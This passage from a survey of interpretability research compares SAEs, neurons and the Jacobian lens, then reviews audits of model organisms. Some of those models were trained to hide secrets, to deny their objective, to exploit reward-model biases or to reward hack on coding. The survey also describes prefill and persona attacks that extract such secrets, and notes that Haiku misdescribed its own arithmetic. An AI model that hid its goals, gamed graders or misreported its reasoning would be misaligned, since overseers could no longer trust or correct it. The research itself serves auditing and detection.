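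An ordinary probe detected harmful intent almost perfectly on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. A classifier that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit its training examples. With about 20 features, it handled familiar prompts well but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Ordinary probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts than probes trained on the original activations. So the SAE had lost some of the information about harmful intent, and choosing better features couldn't have recovered it. The team later gave SAEs a lower priority in its research.

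In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on 113 classification datasets. They looked at conditions where sparse features might have an advantage: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. For each dataset, they chose the ordinary method that did best on held-out examples, then checked whether adding SAE classifiers to the candidates improved the final result. SAE classifiers did best on some datasets, but adding them gave no consistent improvement.

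The choice of baseline probably explains some of the more favourable results. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that one positive study on Gemma models compared SAE classifiers with probes that read only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the ordinary probes combine information from many tokens, the SAE's apparent advantage shrank.

SAEs have also done badly at steering. *Methodological disaster zone* reports that they did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts. In a test that Lamsiyah and colleagues reanalysed, researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B towards a chosen output language. They computed the steering direction by subtracting the average activation on one set of texts from the average on another. This method scored 84.5 with the model's original activations and 42.3 with SAE features, but the two versions used different layers,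 which may explain part of the gap.

Defenders of SAEs reply that these are the wrong tasks, because a probe works only for a property that someone already suspects. Developers can't collect examples of a hidden objective that nobody has thought of, the way they can collect harmful requests. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, and Lamsiyah and colleagues accept that a reusable list of features can support open-ended discovery. The DeepMind team had a small success of this kind when it looked at which features its classifiers used and quickly found misleading patterns in its own dataset.

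The reply is right about what probes can't do, but that doesn't show that SAEs do it well. Kantamneni and colleagues also used SAE features to find misleading patterns and wrong labels in datasets, then got similar results with simple methods that didn't use an SAE. And an SAE can suggest only concepts it has features for. If it has lost information about harmful intent, which is common in the training text, it may well have lost information about rarer concepts too.

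### Are single neurons readable after all?

Researchers trained SAEs because they thought neurons were unreadable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire argued that this was largely a mistake and that the field had misread its most famous evidence for superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have dimensions.

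That evidence came largely from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and almost none of the neurons in its last layer seemed interpretable. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share. He retrained the model with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons easily interpretable. If the network had been combining unrelated concepts because it had too few neurons, these changes shouldn't have helped so much. He also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. The smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for all cars, while the larger ones had neurons for specific kinds of car.

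For language models, he estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's output) have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the other 2% to 4%. In 2023, an OpenAI project he had started found only about 1.7% of a model's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to a process he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron adds nearby meanings as it learns. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This history explains the combination, but an auditor sees only the finished neuron and would still have to work out which meaning applied. Cammarata accepts that his percentages depend on how much weight weak activations get and on what counts as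 one thing.

Neurons are a natural alternative to features because a feed-forward block's output has the same form as an SAE's reconstruction:

output = a(1)·w(1) + a(2)·w(2) + … + a(n)·w(n)

Here a(i) is the strength of neuron i, and w(i) is the fixed vector it adds to the residual stream. The model learned this dictionary itself, so there is no reconstruction error and no second network whose features might be artefacts. However, the sum covers only what one block adds, while an SAE on the residual stream also covers attention and everything earlier layers put into the stream.

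*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already reported that these neurons give as sparse a set of features as SAEs do. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, came out in November. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many feed-forward blocks, or experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%.

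They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron's role. Using only the description, a judge model distinguished passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In another test, they removed the neuron and, in cases where it would be strongly active, replaced it with a simulation based on its description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The second result is more impressive, because random text is an easy comparison. Even with a description as broad as "geography", a judge could distinguish a Colorado neuron's passages from most random ones. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

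In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the model's output as well as what activates them. They read each neuron's vector with the Jacobian lens. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It seems to mix computer security with the Bible if judged by its inputs, but its output is the same for both. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

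Two more results address other objections to neurons. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network, even though Belrose and colleagues had found that activations drift from layer to layer. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. This is good evidence that neurons' outputs can be read as words. Such readings are less useful for identifying intentions, because an auditor who sees "John" still doesn't know whether the model is thinking about hacking.

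### The case against clean neurons

Several prominent researchers were unconvinced by Cammarata's essay. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considered it little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. His objection holds even if Cammarata is right about individual neurons, because someone could know what each neuron responds to and still not know what they do together.

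The number of parts is a problem in itself. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the loss within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families without mixture-of-experts layers. For the model that Tigges and colleagues tested, counting a shared expert that they had left untouched raised the share of neurons kept from about 8% to about 18%.

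The study counts how many neurons a model needs. Despite its title, it doesn't show that neurons are unclear, since each one could be readable even though 286,000 are too many to read. Arora and colleagues use neurons to study particular behaviours, which may depend on far fewer of them. The study raises a more direct doubt about mixture-of-experts models, whose neurons may look selective partly because the model sorts the tokens before the neurons receive them. In two such models, sorting tokens by a standard clustering method made neurons look almost as selective as the model's own sorting did. inneratom-ai hasn't yet run this check on the model from Goodfire's paper.

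The choice of texts could matter just as much. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire's results come from, and whether they hold for jailbreaks, system prompts, nonsense, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. Safety researchers care most about unusual situations, where a description based on ordinary text may fail. testingthewaters proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

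Finding that most neurons are readable wouldn't settle whether superposition exists. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that neurons can mix concepts without superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two concepts along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both concepts, but there are no more concepts than neurons, and the directions are at right angles, so a rotation would separate them completely. Cammarata's results on InceptionV1 are a strong reason to doubt that superposition explains that model's untidy neurons, but they are weaker evidence about how language models store concepts in the residual stream.

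For safety work, neurons currently have much the same strengths and weaknesses as SAE features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by their descriptions and outputs, without labelled examples. The chosen neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labels. They did better at steering, working about as well as trained methods.

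## Intervention experiments on unspoken reasoning

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would probably first work out that the state is Texas. If a tool finds "Texas" in the model's activations, the model may have taken the same step. But the readout would look the same if the model recalled "Austin" from similar sentences in its training data and "Texas" was there only because texts about Dallas tend to be about Texas.

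Replacing Texas with California in the activation can distinguish between these explanations. The model should then answer "Sacramento" if it uses Texas to choose a capital, but still answer "Austin" if it recalls the whole sentence. A swap is better evidence than an ablation because many kinds of damage can make a model give a wrong answer, but few would make it give the capital of California.

### Two-step questions

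Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They first built a replacement model, in which 30 million sparse features replace the neurons of Haiku's feed-forward blocks. The features come from a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, so researchers can trace how one feature affects another. On the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas strengthened features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". The team also found some shortcut reasoning alongside this two-step reasoning.

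The replacement model is only an approximation, so the team tested these links on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Haiku output the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Haiku output words that weren't capitals. For the swap, they took California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". They labelled and grouped the features before measuring these effects, so they couldn't have adjusted the labels to fit the results.

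Replacing Texas with a place that isn't a US state sometimes required a stronger injection than other swaps. In a separate experiment, which turned a request for an antonym into one for a synonym, the team had to set the new features to six times their normal strength. Results like these show that later layers can use a feature, but they are weaker evidence about what happens at normal strength.

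Haiku's silent arithmetic is less like a person's. For 36 + 59, one group of features estimated that the sum was near 92, while another computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When the team asked Haiku how it got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which is not what the features showed. The features for adding a 6 and a 9 were also active when Haiku had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* in an academic citation. When the team replaced them with features for adding two 9s, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

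Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these. The examples show that Haiku sometimes reasons in several unspoken steps, but not how often.

### Planning a rhyme

A model writing a rhyming couplet may choose the rhyme word long before it outputs it. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. They had expected the model to pick "rabbit" at the last moment. Steering on these features changed the last word only when the team did it at the line break. Steering there also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. When the team suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a transition that led to "habit".

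The team then injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems, and the next line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. In the examples they show, the new endings don't rhyme. After a first line ending in "light", Haiku wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." The injection may therefore override the rhyme instead of giving the model a new one to plan around. The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Either the replacement model lacked the right features for the others, or Haiku doesn't always plan.

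Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the carrot couplet on Claude Opus 4.6 with a natural language autoencoder (NLA). The NLA's description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit several times. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, then used the edited version to steer the model. This worked about half the time, and some of the results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers suggest that the mixed results may be because the plan matters most at a different layer, is spread over several tokens, or was reconstructed imperfectly by the NLA.

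An experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* is more convincing because the ending still rhymed after the intervention. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the Jacobian lens (J-lens) showed "fight" at the start of the second line, and the model ended that line with "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced the direction for "fight" with the one for "light", the ending became "morning light". The model wrote "morning" instead of "coming" before it reached the rhyme, so the planned rhyme affected its choice of an earlier word.

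### Swapping concepts with the J-lens

To swap two concepts, s and t, Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly the activation pointed along each one's J-lens direction, v, and exchanged the two strengths:

h′ = h + (c(t) − c(s)) · v(s) + (c(s) − c(t)) · v(t)

Here c(s) and c(t) are the strengths before the swap. If an activation contains "spider" at strength 4 and "ant" at strength 1, the swap changes "spider" to 1 and "ant" to 4 and leaves everything outside those two directions the same.

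One of their prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the model's top answer from 8 to 6. The researchers repeated this on 50 two-step questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer that matched the replacement became the model's top choice in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

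The direction for "spider" might overlap with the one for "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly, without an intermediate step. To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers and compared the layers at which each swap worked. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network, whereas both swaps should have worked at the same depth if overlap were the explanation.

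The unspoken step can also be a decision. In one test, the model saw a record of earlier choices between A and B, ending in A, and read that the last outcome had made it happy or sad. It had to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch, then reply with one letter. The prompt mentioned both strategies, but at the full stop that ended it, the J-lens mainly showed words like "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. Swapping these flipped the model's choice in both versions. There is no obvious reason for the model to represent a strategy at a full stop unless it is going to use it. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who wrote *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* at Anthropic's request, could not think of a good alternative explanation.

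The J-lens can show a calculation unrelated to the text the model is writing. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on calculating 3² − 2 while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the fragment "ook" in "crookedly", the readout moved through the layers from "arithmetic" and "math" to "nine" and then "seven". In the last layers it switched to "edly", the next fragment to copy. In a larger set of such trials, the target, like the calculation here, almost never appeared in the readout when the instructions didn't mention it. It appeared more often when the model was told to ignore it, and most often when the model was told to think about it.

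This result is only a readout. Copying the sentence doesn't require the number seven, so changing the number couldn't show whether the model uses it. Better evidence comes from Opus 4.5's answer to (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the J-lens's ranking in that order. The researchers then copied activations between prompts and found that the numbers affected the answer at the depths where the lens had shown them.

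### How much of a concept the J-lens captures

Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as all the activations that can be built from a few J-lens directions, usually no more than 25, using only positive strengths. There are so many J-lens directions that, without a limit on how many are used, a mixture of them could rebuild nearly any activation. The J-space part of an activation never accounted for more than 10% of its variance, so a J-lens readout leaves most of the activation undescribed.

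To measure how much this small part matters, the researchers first asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. When they replaced "Soccer" with "Rugby", the model named rugby. They did this for 14 categories, using only replacements that had not been among the model's ten most likely answers.

They then found a direction for each concept without using the J-lens. For example, they averaged activations from prompts about a concept and subtracted the average for other concepts. They split each direction into its J-space component and the remainder, and repeated the swaps with each part. They did the same for the unspoken steps in 90 two-step questions. In a final version, they swapped the remainder while holding the J-space at its original values, so that later layers could not rebuild the concept there.

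| What the researchers swapped | Naming test: new word in top five | Two-step questions: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Pure J-lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of the concept | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

In the naming test, the J-space component typically held only 6% to 7% of the variance in a concept's direction, yet it had far more effect than the rest of the direction. This is partly because the J-lens picks out directions that make the model more likely to output a word. The researchers also rescaled every change to the same size, so the test doesn't show how much each part contributes at its natural strength. The two-step results are more informative because the model never outputs the intermediate concept. In those tests, the rest of the direction had a noticeable effect, but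 mostly because later layers used it to restore the concept to the J-space.

If the model stores a concept in one place for many purposes, the same swap should work for many questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the expected answer ranked first in only 76, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Most failures occurred where the original concept had been weak in the lens. Swaps worked least well for number words, perhaps because the model processes small numbers outside the J-space or because the lens has poor directions for them.

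### Tasks that bypass the J-space

A concept that appears in a readout can affect the model's output on one task and not on another. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model short passages in various languages and swapped the name of the language in the model's activations while it read the question. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" and asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they made the same swap and asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The J-lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in both tasks.

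A model can also use information that the J-lens doesn't show. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it breaks each line at roughly the right column, so it must be tracking the length. But the J-lens showed no numbers during this task, and swapping any count in the forties for one in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked the model how long the lines were, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

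Researchers can therefore read and change some of a model's silent steps, but they can't assume that they see all of them. A habit from training, such as flattering the user, might work more like breaking lines than like answering a two-step question. In that case, it could shape an answer without entering the J-space.

A broader test removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every token, except those for words the model was about to output. The heaviest version reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero. Sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions were almost unaffected, while translation, summarisation and sonnet writing got much worse. On mathematics problems, the model lost much less accuracy when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. This suggests that writing down intermediate results reduces the need to hold them in the J-space. If so,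 the J-lens may be most useful when the model doesn't write out its reasoning.

### Other models and other lenses

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia tried to reproduce the main experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Swaps in the naming test had a weak effect in the right direction, and swaps of concepts between languages worked. The experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed. Nanda thinks this could be because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker model.

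On two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that Qwen could answer only easy questions, where the two concepts are closely related. For example, the model might represent champagne as generally French and add the idea of a capital city to get Paris, without needing France as a separate step. He still finds Anthropic's evidence for silent intermediate steps persuasive, partly because the intermediate swap worked in some layers of Claude where the answer swap did not.

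His team also found what may be a different kind of silent step. On ambiguous sentences such as "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat," the J-lens for Qwen often showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean". Qwen normally explained the pun, but when the researchers steered it away from these tokens, it praised the nutritional value of eggs. These tokens may reflect a process for resolving ambiguity. But ablating them had little effect, so it is also possible that the steering disrupted the model more generally.

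The experiments on Claude involve only a few steps of unspoken reasoning, and newer models can do more. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Swaps that work on a question about spiders may not work on a long calculation, because the model could represent the same result in several places.

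The choice of lens affects which intermediate concepts a researcher finds. One example in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) uses a text that describes a boot striking a sphere but avoids the word "ball". At a middle layer, the J-lens gave the name of the sport a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens showed fragments of punctuation at about 0.001. In another model, Huginn-0125, the logit lens showed the right word weakly, and the J-lens showed it more strongly. Nanda points out that most of the J-lens's measured advantage comes from including effects on later tokens. A version that counts only the current token does only slightly better than the logit lens.

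A fair comparison should give every tool the same activation to read. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* does this when it compares its lenses with Oracle Lens, which describes activations in short phrases. WorkspaceBench is a benchmark for lenses that read a model's internal working memory. In *the logit lens zoo*, an overview of the many logit lens variants, mischief (2026) recommends it as a guide to what these lenses should do well.

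Even a tool that finds the right concepts may not help an investigator predict what would change a model's answer. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested this by editing prompts instead of activations. Its system, CHIVE, searches for unexpected behaviour in language models and explains it by changing parts of the prompt. When AI agents tried to predict the results of these edits, those with tools for reading activations did no better than those that only read the transcript.

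## Reading planted secrets and objectives from activations

When a question has an obvious intermediate step, such as "spider", researchers know what a lens should show. They don't know a model's secrets or aims in advance unless someone planted them, so several teams have tested the tools on model organisms, which are models deliberately given a secret or objective.

### Three models that keep a secret

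Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they have it. The simplest, called Taboo, gives hints about a secret word such as "gold" without writing it. The word does not appear in its training data, so the model has to infer it from hints about Olympic victories and wedding rings.

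The User Gender model has two versions, one that answers as if the user were a woman and one that answers as if the user were a man. If a user asks how much iron to eat, the first recommends 18 mg a day and mentions menstruation, while the second recommends 8 mg. Both versions reply that they can't name the user's gender when asked.

The last model receives an ordinary question together with an instruction in Base64 code. If the instruction decodes to "deliver your message as a telegram", the model answers in telegram style but won't reveal what the code means. This secret is in the prompt, while the other two models' secrets are only in their weights. All three models did far better on tasks that required the secret than the same models before this training, so they had learned it.

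### From activations to a guess

The researchers gave each tool's output to an auditor, a smaller language model used to guess the secret. The auditor's input also included one prompt, the reply to it, and the kind of secret to look for. A tool's contribution is the difference between the auditor's scores with and without that tool's output.

The researchers chose a layer and token positions for the logit lens in each task. For the secret word, they applied the lens at layer 32 to the tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn. For gender, they applied it at layer 23 to first-person pronouns in the user's message, and for the hidden instruction, they applied it at layer 50 to the encoded text itself. The auditor received the lens's 100 most probable tokens for the secret word, 200 for gender and up to 10 for the instruction. In a variant, instead of using the unembedding matrix, the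 researchers looked for the tokens whose input vectors were most similar to the activation.

The sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were public ones that other groups had trained on the original models. Many features are active on almost any text, so the team ranked them with a formula borrowed from search engines:

score(f) = (average strength of f at the chosen positions) × log(1 / share of all tokens on which f is active)

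Suppose one feature has an average strength of 10 and is active on half of all tokens, while another has an average strength of 2 and is active on one token in a thousand. With natural logarithms, the common feature scores about 6.9 and the rare one about 13.8, so the rare one ranks higher. The auditor received either the labels of the top features or the tokens closest to those features' directions.

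Some of these choices depended on knowing what sort of secret the model had. Someone who didn't suspect that a model was tracking gender would have no particular reason to read its pronouns.

### How the tools compare with clever prompting

The team tested two sets of prompts. Ordinary prompts were everyday requests, such as asking for a hint or for advice on improving posture. Direct prompts were attempts to make the model reveal the secret, which it usually refused to do.

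The team also tried black-box methods on the direct prompts. In a prefill attack, the researcher writes the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. In user persona sampling, the model continues the user's side of the conversation, where its training to keep the secret may not apply.

The figures for the word and for gender are percentages of correct guesses. For the instruction, the auditor made five guesses, GPT-4 rated each guess's similarity to the true instruction, and the best rating counted.

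| What the auditor received | Word, ordinary | Word, direct | Instruction, ordinary | Instruction, direct | Gender, ordinary | Gender, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and reply only | 42.1 | 1.1 | 23.7 | 13.4 | 51.8 | 50.5 |
| Logit-lens tokens | 84.0 | 4.1 | 18.5 | 21.4 | 68.2 | 66.2 |
| Tokens most similar to the activation | 85.1 | 2.8 | 48.8 | 52.2 | 55.7 | 57.9 |
| SAE feature labels | 62.4 | 1.4 | 19.9 | 26.3 | 85.4 | 87.0 |
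| Tokens closest to SAE features | 84.7 | 2.9 | 35.0 | 42.5 | 57.6 | 60.7 |
| Prefill attack | – | 4.3 | – | 95.9 | – | 95.5 |
| User persona sampling | – | 7.2 | – | 96.8 | – | 97.7 |

The white-box tools clearly helped the auditor uncover some secrets. Logit-lens tokens doubled its success on the secret word with ordinary prompts, and feature labels raised its accuracy on gender from chance to 85%. When the researchers ran the same text through the original models, the auditor's success rates were only 19% and 50%, so the information came from the secret-keeping models, not the text. But no tool was best for every secret, and the logit lens lowered the score on the hidden instruction with ordinary prompts.

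On direct prompts, the black-box methods did best for all three secrets, scoring above 95 on two of them. Nearly every method failed on the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse a direct question without retrieving the secret, so a lens would have nothing to read. The lens did much better when the model was giving hints and so had to draw on the word. An earlier study, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), also recovered a secret word while a model was talking about it. An SAE feature for "smile" was strongly active on several tokens of a reply that didn't contain the word.

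Activation oracles later improved on the white-box results. When Karvonen and colleagues asked their oracle a single question about each model's activations, it named the secret word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier white-box method. On the hidden instruction it scored 59%, against 52%. That is still far below a prefill attack's score.

White-box tools may also be unnecessary for finding these secrets. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that a person or a capable model could probably uncover them through a longer conversation.

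### A model trained to please its graders

An objective is harder to plant than a word, because the model has to act on it in situations that its training didn't cover. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built a model whose objective is to get high scores from reward models. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe how the original team built the model and how they made their own version from Llama 3.3 70B. The training had three parts:

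1. The model read invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models. According to these documents, reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, numbers with unnecessary decimal places, and answers that recommend films.
2. The model learned to exploit the biases. Marks and colleagues used example answers and reinforcement learning. The replication used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.
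3. The model learned to deny its objective under questioning. This fits the story in the documents, which list a severe penalty for admitting that such flaws affect a model's behaviour.

In the second part, Marks and colleagues trained the model to exploit 47 of the 52 biases. It had read about the other five but had never been rewarded for exploiting them. If it exploits those five anyway, it has probably learned something more general than 47 separate habits, such as doing whatever reward models are supposed to like. The replication trained its model on 46 biases and held out five. DPO training increased exploitation of both groups, but a version trained only to imitate high-scoring answers did not generalise to the held-out biases.

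Before denial training, an automated interrogator could get the replicated model to describe its objective. Afterwards the confession rate was close to zero, even when the interrogator was given the secret and wrote the beginning of the model's answers. User persona sampling also failed, although it had occasionally worked on the original model. Prefill attacks may have worked so well on the User Gender model because it was trained on only 150 refusals to name a user's gender. The case for reading activations is stronger when denial training covers more kinds of questioning.

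Sheshadri and colleagues tried this with a public SAE for Llama. They added up each feature's strength on the assistant token over many prompts and inspected the 20 features with the highest totals. Feature 30277, one of these, was active wherever the model exploited a bias, such as by adding a country's population in brackets or encouraging the user to vote. It was also active on the invented documents, so the model seems to have a shared representation for these quite different habits and the story behind them.

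An auditor might still have missed the feature. In the original Llama model, it responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text, though also to text about machine learning. A label based on those examples would give little hint of a hidden objective. The researchers don't know whether finding the feature would have helped an auditing team.

### "Reward" and "bias" on an arithmetic question

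*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) applied the Jacobian lens (J-lens) to the original model on three kinds of prompt: neutral ones such as "What is 17 times 23?"; requests that invite a bias, such as one for a banana bread recipe; and questions about the model itself. The paper checked whether "reward" or "bias" was among the lens's top 25 tokens in the middle layers at the start of each response.

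Both words appeared consistently for all three kinds of prompt, most often when the prompt invited a bias. Neither appeared on any prompt in a baseline model without the objective. The logit lens showed neither word at the same positions in the misaligned model.

The baseline comparison rules out the J-lens showing these words for any model. However, the researchers knew which words to look for. In their examples, "reward" and "bias" were mixed in with ordinary words such as "assistant", "chat" and "prompt". An auditor who didn't know the answer would have to notice them among 25 tokens for every layer, which would be much easier with a clean model for comparison.

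### Four checkpoints of a model that cheats at coding

The same team studied a model that earlier researchers had taught to reward hack on coding tasks. They compared four checkpoints:

- a baseline with ordinary fine-tuning
- a model fine-tuned on invented documents that describe particular coding hacks
- the same model after reinforcement learning on coding tasks, when it had learned to hack and had become misaligned more broadly
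- the same model after safety training, which made it behave well in chat but not in longer coding tasks

The researchers gave each checkpoint 40 ordinary coding prompts. Half asked for a function for the user's own system, and the other half included a test that the code had to pass. They then counted how often words such as "fake", "trick", "fraud", "secretly" and "hidden" appeared in the J-lens's top 10. Anyone could write such a list before an audit, so this test depends less on knowing the answer than the search for "reward" and "bias" did.

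One prompt asked for a program to check credit card numbers. The researchers made the response begin with "I" and read the activations at that token. The baseline showed "code", "request" and "prompt", while the other three checkpoints showed words like "fake", "secretly" and "deliberately". Across all 40 prompts, the baseline showed almost no deception words and the other three showed many. The signal was weaker when the researchers instead averaged over the first 20 tokens of the model's own response.

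Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the J-lens could be used to screen for misalignment that comes from training. But the deception words were already common at the second checkpoint, after the model had read the documents and before reinforcement learning had rewarded it for hacking. The lens may have been detecting what the model had read about rather than its goals.

### An aim or a trace of the training data?

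Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can leave traces that a tool can read on completely unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found them in 33 model organisms, including some Taboo models. They ran the original and fine-tuned versions of each model on 10,000 passages of web text and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five token positions, j:

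δ(j) = average of [h(fine-tuned, j) − h(original, j)]

Anything specific to one passage mostly averages out. What remains is whatever the fine-tuned model adds to every text.

They turned this difference into tokens with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which inserts an activation into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word. With Patchscope, between 20% and 80% of the top tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the kind of organism and the model. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the relevant tokens included "stocks" and "investments". Steering a model with the difference also produced text that resembled its fine-tuning data.

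An AI agent that received these results identified the broad objective for 91% of the organisms. The best agent that could only chat with them identified it for 39%, even with ten times as many questions.

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time. They tested this by replacing the part of the activation along the difference with the original model's value. Predictions of the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models, while predictions of ordinary text improved in two. Broad fine-tuning of the kind that turns a base model into a chat assistant left few or no traces.

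The "reward" and "bias" readings may well reflect the documents the model was trained on rather than an objective. Those documents were about reward models and their biases, and the words appeared even on an arithmetic question. The baseline can't rule this out, because it lacked the objective altogether. A better control would be a model that had read the same documents but had no tendency to exploit the biases. If "reward" and "bias" appeared there too, they would be evidence that a model had read the documents, not that it had the objective.

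The coding model's results are harder to explain as a constant trace. The J-lens found no deception words on non-coding prompts at any checkpoint. The signal also grew during reinforcement learning on coding tasks and shrank during safety training, so to some extent it followed the model's behaviour. This rise and fall is better evidence of a disposition than the presence of the words alone. It doesn't prove one, because a coding prompt could still activate an association with documents about coding hacks, and practising the hacks could strengthen that association.

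These tools can also reveal words that don't appear in the training data. Minder and colleagues included a model that had acquired a preference for cats by training only on sequences of numbers, and its trace gave "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". The Taboo models' secret words were missing from their training data too.

Cywiński and colleagues ran into this confound. For an earlier draft, they trained the Taboo and User Gender models without unrelated chat data, and the white-box tools did unrealistically well on Taboo. For the current version, they added ten times as much unrelated data as secret-related data. The lens then succeeded on hints but failed on refusals, which suggests that the added data worked, since a constant trace should have been readable in both.

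### Same behaviour, different readability

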